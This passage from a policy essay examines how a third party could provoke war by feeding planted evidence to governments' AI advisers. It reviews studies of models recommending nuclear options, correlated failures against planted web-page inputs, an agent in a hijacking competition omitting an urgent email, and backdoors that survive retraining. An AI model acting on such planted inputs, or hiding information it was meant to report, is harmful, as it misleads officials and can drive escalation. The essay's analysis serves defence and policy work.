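The models' advice varied greatly with the state they were advising. On average, the eight models chose the nuclear options in 31.1 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 19.9 per cent when advising Pakistan and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest share. India was among the three lowest, so one model serving both India and Pakistan in the same crisis would not give them the same advice. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation may be appropriate, since Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use. They also note that models often cited a state's own policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

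They also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. A forged report of an imminent attack would carry much the same message. The effects on a single answer were moderate. The nuclear share of answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

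The models' inconsistency is a bigger obstacle to a provoker who counts on two related advisers reacting the same way. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had already found that rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. Even if two copies of one model accept the same false report, one may recommend a threat and the other restraint.

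An official could easily check for this inconsistency by asking the same question several times. This would expose a recommendation that came up by chance, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. Of the eight models, Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

The test has gaps that matter here. All the questions were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent showing that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. The five options also left out asking for more information, consulting an ally and privately sounding out the rival, the steps that Cold War sceptics of catalytic war relied on. When the team offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach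 conditions to them.

### Following a real war

In the spring of 2026, Li, Li and Zhou tested models on a crisis whose outcome nobody knew, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. For *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), they picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one they gave the models only news published before it, from a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and asked them to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers could later check the answers to 42 of the questions. They also asked five broader questions at every moment, including whether the conflict would become a global war.

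No model at any of the 11 moments predicted a traditional world war, with major nuclear powers fighting each other directly. As the fighting spread and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped, the models began to describe a regional war with worldwide economic effects. They generally discounted Iranian officials' fiercest threats and expected Iran to aim at military targets.

This is limited evidence of caution. The researchers asked the models for a forecast, and "no world war" is the safe forecast in almost any crisis. The models were observers, not advisers to a government that believed itself the next target. The news was also genuine, with no planted report that, for example, Russia was preparing to strike.

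The study is more useful for comparing how models from different companies treat the same contradictory evidence. On 27 February, news reports described both a huge American military build-up and "significant progress" in talks with Iran in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to the talks and rated it fairly likely that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this much less likely, on the grounds that the build-up had created its own momentum. The strikes began the next day. Officials with access to all three models would have seen a disagreement worth investigating, which they would have missed if all their advisers had run on one model.

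Gemini also rated British entry into the war more likely than the other models did, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. A provoker can produce loud public statements more easily than troop movements, and could also place one story in several outlets. Li and colleagues deliberately left in different news organisations' reports of the same event, to imitate the volume of material a real forecaster would face. A model might mistake several copies of a planted story for independent confirmation, as Nasser may have done with the three Soviet messages in 1967. The study did not test this.

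### Whether people follow a wrong machine

The main objection to the scenario is that leaders discount warnings, ask for corroboration and usually have political reasons to wait. In most past cases of planted evidence, somebody checked it before the worst happened.

Experiments on automation bias test the first part of this objection. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Control rounds had no recommendation.

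People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some knowledge, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People also switched more often, by about 3.5 percentage points, in harder rounds with less time or a hidden feature. Officials who have used chatbots for a year or two may be near the 25 per cent peak.

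Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds, before any advice | 52% | 77% |
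| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow the AI's right answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows differ because the AI was wrong in only about half the rounds. The third row is the relevant one for a false alarm, and it suggests that cadets follow a wrong AI about one time in twelve.

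The last row gives the sceptics only poor evidence that officers would dismiss a machine's warning, although it appears to show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected right advice nine times out of ten, so the count probably includes many rounds in which the person already had the right answer and the AI agreed. The number of rounds analysed is also close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which supports this explanation.

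The cadets' lower error rate may not be due to their training either. They took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI mistakes familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task had not changed. Participants' attitudes to AI could have changed, though. The cadets were about 22, answered for a tiny amount of course credit and risked nothing by being wrong. Nobody in either study was a senior official, and the adviser was a label on a recommendation rather than a system that could generate arguments for its advice.

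Two other findings suggest that a good adviser is more dangerous in this respect than a mediocre one. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5 against 4.6 per cent) when they heard that the source had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An adviser with a hidden flaw would be right nearly all the time, so officials would have good reason to trust it when the provoker exploited the flaw.

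Distrust of a machine does not always make people cautious. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. People who already expect an attack may ignore a reassuring adviser and follow one that confirms their fear.

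Human judgment may still limit escalation if people are less inclined to escalate than their AI advisers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave national security experts and language models the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China in 2026. Players recommended a response to the president and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, with the aims of protecting American forces and avoiding escalation. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. But the experts and the models played separately, so the game did not test the question that matters for an AI adviser, which is whether experts would have moved towards a model's recommendation after reading it.

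### When two agencies agree

The demand for corroboration is the strongest part of the sceptics' case because even an official who believes an AI adviser's warning can ask another agency whether it sees the same thing. But the second agency may be using a related model or reading the same planted page, so its agreement may add almost no evidence.

In an example with invented figures, an attack is coming on 1 per cent of the occasions when officials consult their two advisers. Each adviser raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. φ is again the correlation between the two advisers' answers.

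| What officials hear | Real chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One adviser raises the alarm | 8% |
| Two independent advisers raise it | 45% |
| Two advisers with φ = 0.6 raise it | 12% |

As in the earlier calculation with the same error rate, a φ of 0.6 makes a joint false alarm more than six times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. Officials who treat the two alarms as independent will think war is nearly as likely as not, even though the second alarm has barely changed the odds. Correlations this large are plausible, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached 0.66 in the experiment with planted buttons and links on web pages, though that experiment tested clicking on a page, not judging a rival.

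This problem arises within one government, even if the rival's adviser has nothing in common with its own. Agencies of the same state are also more likely to share a supplier than agencies of two hostile states. Common models may therefore help a provoker more by making each government's internal checks worthless than by making the two governments err together. The provoker would still have to find a flaw on each side, but each flaw would mislead more of that side's agencies.

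Officials can reduce the danger by seeking a different kind of evidence, such as a satellite image that an analyst examines directly, or by asking the rival, but first they have to know that their sources are related. When one agent's report reaches a minister through three departments, somebody can trace it back, but it is harder to see that two products with different names run on the same base model. None of the experiments above gave people two advisers and varied how closely related they were, so nobody yet knows whether officials would take such a relationship into account.

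The third part of the objection, that leaders have political reasons to wait, hardly appears in the simulations, whose leaders have no parliament, allies or voters to answer to. When politics did come up, it sometimes favoured action. Before the strikes on Iran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the size of the American deployment had made it politically damaging for the president to stand down. After Iran's supreme leader was killed, GPT-5.4 argued that his successor would need to look strong. An adviser that makes such arguments gives an official reasons to act, and those reasons may be sound even when the evidence that set off the crisis is false.

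Time also limits how much checking a government can do. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that, in the war against Iran, an American system called Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. That was for choosing targets in a war already under way, where speed is valuable. A government deciding whether to start a war can use the hours its software saves for checking.

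## Agreements and procedures that could stop a provocation

A government with time to check a warning can ask the rival about it, re-examine the evidence, or both. Washington and Moscow spent about a quarter of a century building ways to ask each other. Washington and Beijing have only begun to do the same for AI and have published few details.

### The agreements between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum that created the hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It provided for a teleprinter circuit "for use in time of emergency" and made each government responsible for delivering the other's messages promptly to its own leader. The memorandum does not require either side to send a message or answer one.

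On 8 June 1967, during the war that followed the false Soviet report to Egypt, the hotline came closest to serving the purpose Schelling had proposed. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the coast of Sinai. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in his memoirs that for about 70 minutes his government did not know who was responsible. After Israel admitted the attack and called it an error, he told Kosygin over the hotline that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate, so Moscow did not have to guess what they were doing. But the message explained an American movement, and it came after Israel had identified itself as the attacker.

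The two governments took on firmer duties in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which they signed on 30 September 1971. FAS's *Accidents Measures Agreement*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that they would use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification". Each side must immediately tell the other about any of the following if it could create a risk of nuclear war:

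- an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation;
- unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect;
- signs of interference with those systems or with their communications.

According to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, each side must also announce planned missile launches that go beyond its territory in the direction of the other. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act in a way that is hard to misinterpret and may ask the other for information.

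Under the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, a government does not need to know who caused an incident before it has to report it. This duty would clearly cover the missiles of unknown origin that Kahn imagined in 1962. In 1985 the two governments added a common understanding that their duty to consult extends to nuclear incidents involving unknown or unauthorised individuals or groups, including terrorists. The clause on interference comes closest to covering an attack on an AI adviser, but it applies only to missile-warning systems. A forged video of a rival's generals would trigger none of these duties. A successful false flag wouldn't either, because the victim would think it already knew who was responsible.

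Neither government is publicly known to have used the 1971 agreement to expose a third party. Two false alarms suggest that they did not come to use it routinely either. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a mass Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded training data into a live system. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain after the press reported the error. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and is not known to have called Washington.

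The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War covers far more situations. Washington and Moscow must begin urgent consultations if relations between them, or between other countries, appear to involve a risk of nuclear war. This duty would cover a crisis started by a third party, even without a detonation or a radar alarm. But the agreement sets out no procedure and does not affect either side's right of self-defence or its obligations to allies. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it for the United States, considered the final text rather banal and only marginally useful.

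The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 tested the agreement four months later. Brezhnev warned that Soviet forces might intervene alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. In his reply, President Richard Nixon cited the agreement as a reason for Moscow to hold back. Nixon already knew his rival's position, so the episode does not show how the agreement would work if both sides were mistaken about the facts.

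The last and most practical arrangement was the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1987 to reduce the risk of war from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The centres exchange the routine notices that arms treaties require and can also carry other messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that staff test the line with human contact every two hours. They argue that the centres have proved their worth but concede that their contribution is hard to measure.

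Constant use also makes a channel harder to counterfeit. The hoax caller who reached Zardari in 2008 used an ordinary phone line and took advantage of how rarely governments on the edge of a crisis call each other. He could not have joined a circuit on which the same two offices spoke every two hours. India and Pakistan had signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 2007, but it did not cover hoax calls, and the denial that ended the scare came through Washington.

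In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the use of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to serious cyber incidents. The United States used this channel in 2016 to warn Russia, the suspected attacker, against interfering in its election. The victim of a false-flag attack would instead be contacting an innocent suspect, and would have to take its answer seriously.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

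The United States and China have no published equivalent of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a system that launches by itself, but it does not restrict an AI adviser. Leaders in both capitals could keep this promise and still order strikes on the basis of planted evidence that their advisers had misread.

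After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

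Even a strict rule would not ensure that the human is well informed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start a war are still lacking.

The channel for AI incidents is more relevant. China and the United States held official talks on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first round in the United States in September, according to a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

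After the summit in Washington that month, each government published its own description, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses the term "AI incidents". Both also provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither defines an incident.

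On 10 November, Bessent said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN gives 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

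Whether planted evidence counts as an incident depends on terms that the United States and China have yet to publish. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had other events in mind. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks that use AI, which would cover a forged video or a hack that a third party carried out with AI tools. It is less clear whether her category would cover an ordinary web page that misled an AI adviser, because the attacker need not have used AI.

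Both governments have expressed general concern about third parties. In September, Xi spoke of jointly guarding against malicious use of AI. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, would limit cooperation to shared risks, including attacks by non-state actors. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has warned that the two powers could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for intentional escalation, a risk similar to James Johnson's first scenario.

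The wording of an agreement on reporting AI incidents matters less in a crisis than it seems, because a deceived government would think it had found preparations for an attack, not an AI incident. It would need military and diplomatic channels to ask about those preparations, and the channels between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023. Beijing therefore closed the line when a provoker would have found the two sides most suspicious of each other.

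Officials from the two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the governments have agreed to finish a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. If the memorandum copied the 1971 rule on unexplained incidents and extended it beyond nuclear ones, it would do more against a provoker than the AI channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency. The tests that the American and Russian centres run every two hours are an example of such a habit.

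### Checks inside one government

Checks on an AI adviser's warning take less effort than diplomacy and do not require a rival's consent. But officials may skip them when a situation is tense, as Zardari's staff skipped a sensible procedure in 2008. Officials are more likely to perform a check in a crisis if they perform it on every alert, including routine ones, than if they reserve it for emergencies.

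An analyst would trace each of the adviser's alerts to the original document, find out who produced it, and count reports with the same origin as one source. The three warnings Egypt received in 1967 would then have counted as one. Tracing would also expose inputs that mislead a model but not a person.

Tracing fails when the original is a convincing forgery. It can also produce a true but misleading answer, as when the caller ID in 2008 led to a number in Delhi. Agencies protect their sources by hiding them from one another, so an analyst may not be able to trace a report to its origin. If the adviser's suspicion of the rival comes from poisoned or inherited training, there is no document to trace. The analyst would see genuine but ambiguous reports and an interpretation that seemed reasonable.

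Before any serious step, officials could require at least one piece of evidence that has not passed through a language model, such as a satellite image that an analyst has examined directly or a conversation with a foreign counterpart. This would stop them from confirming an AI adviser's error with more of its own output.

The rule is hard to follow because a model has already influenced the evidence if software chooses which images an analyst sees or translates an intercepted call. If an adviser leaves out a reassuring report, as an agent in the hijacking competition left out an urgent email, nobody will notice the error by checking what it included. People are biased too, and the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a machine that was right.

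**Consulting models of different descent.** The benefit can be calculated from the earlier invented example, in which each adviser raises the alarm in 90 per cent of real attacks and on 10 per cent of other occasions. Suppose one adviser has raised the alarm and officials ask a second.

| Correlation between the advisers (φ) | Second adviser contradicts a false alarm | Second adviser contradicts a real one |
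|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 4% |
| 1 (in effect the same system) | 0% | 0% |

In this example a contradiction lowers the chance of an attack from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, whatever the value of φ. Dissent from a closely related adviser is therefore as informative as dissent from an unrelated one, but officials will hear it far less often when they need it. They should treat it as a strong reason to stop and investigate.

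Korgul and colleagues' results for OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that choosing two suppliers does not guarantee a low φ. It also helps little against a forgery that would fool any reader. A ministry could estimate φ by giving both advisers the same false reports and counting how often they fail together, though a provoker might use a kind of input the ministry had not thought of.

States also need a rule for what happens when their AI advisers disagree, because otherwise officials can pick the answer that fits what they already believe. Sending the evidence to human analysts after any disagreement would prevent this, but it would delay the response to some real attacks.

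**Slowing decisions.** Kahn's "stops" protect against errors from any cause, including flaws that nobody has found. Governments could apply them mainly to steps that are hard to reverse or that frighten the rival, such as moving missile launchers, and allow quieter precautions immediately. A delay of a few hours would have been enough for the checks that ended the 2008 scare.

The risk of delaying a response depends on the forces involved. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may not believe it can wait. A delay helps only if officials use it to check the evidence, because a provoker can use the same hours to plant more. If the provoker targets both states, a delay by one also leaves the other free to act.

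### Repairing a common flaw together

A shared base model may also help the two governments. Suppose American testers discover that their adviser reads a certain kind of doctored document as proof of an imminent attack. A Chinese adviser built on the same model probably has the same flaw. Washington could warn Beijing, and both could repair their advisers before a provoker found the flaw.

A state has a selfish reason to give such a warning, because if it repairs only its own adviser, a deceived rival can still attack it. If the warning made the deception impossible in the earlier example of the conflict game, the rival's overall chance of being hawkish during an attempted provocation would fall from 23 to 20 per cent. With the high threshold for war, it would fall from 5.9 to 1 per cent. The gain is largest when the two rivals would otherwise have been unlikely to fight.

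Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. In the early 1960s the United States developed electronic locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a weapon. In 1962 a Defense Department official described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it and so keep rogue officers from using its weapons. Describing the locks did not reveal how to defeat the American ones, whereas a state that described a flaw in a base model shared with its rival would reveal how to exploit its own AI adviser.

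A government that finds a flaw its AI adviser may share with a rival's has several reasons not to warn the rival. Its intelligence service may want to use the flaw to mislead the rival's adviser in wartime. The warning would reveal something about which model the government uses, and perhaps how it learned which one the rival uses. The warning might also leak, before either side had finished its repairs, to people who want to exploit the flaw. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and a report of an unrepaired weakness would be highly sensitive. Washington may also not know whether the flaw is common, because Chinese tenders do not show which version of a model a unit installed. Even officials who favoured a warning would have to defend giving technical help to a military rival while their government was tightening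 controls on chips.

The rival also has good reasons for suspicion. A state planning an attack would want its target to believe that a certain kind of warning was unreliable, so during a crisis a guilty state would claim "your adviser is wrong about us" just as an innocent one would. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar problem, in which even a leader who plans to attack would propose calm.

However, a flaw is easier to prove than an intention. Washington could send an example input, and Chinese engineers could run it on their own copy of the adviser without having to take Washington's word. They could then design their own repair instead of accepting American software. The test would show that the adviser misreads such inputs, but not that a particular alarming report was one of them. A warning would therefore be much more credible in peacetime than in a crisis, when the recipient would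 have little time to test it and good reason to question its timing.

The repair may also be slow or incomplete, because defences against planted instructions let some attacks through, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived further training on clean data. Until the repair is finished, the recipient could at least send inputs of that kind to human analysts.

Governments might not have to speak to each other, because a researcher or the model's developer could publish the flaw. Both militaries would then learn of it at the same time, without having to question a rival's motives, but the provoker would learn of it too. A company can quickly update a chatbot that it runs itself, while a ministry that downloaded a public model has to apply any repair to its own adapted copy. Public disclosure therefore works best if developers first privately alert the organisations that use their models, but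 a developer that lets anyone download its model often doesn't know who uses it.
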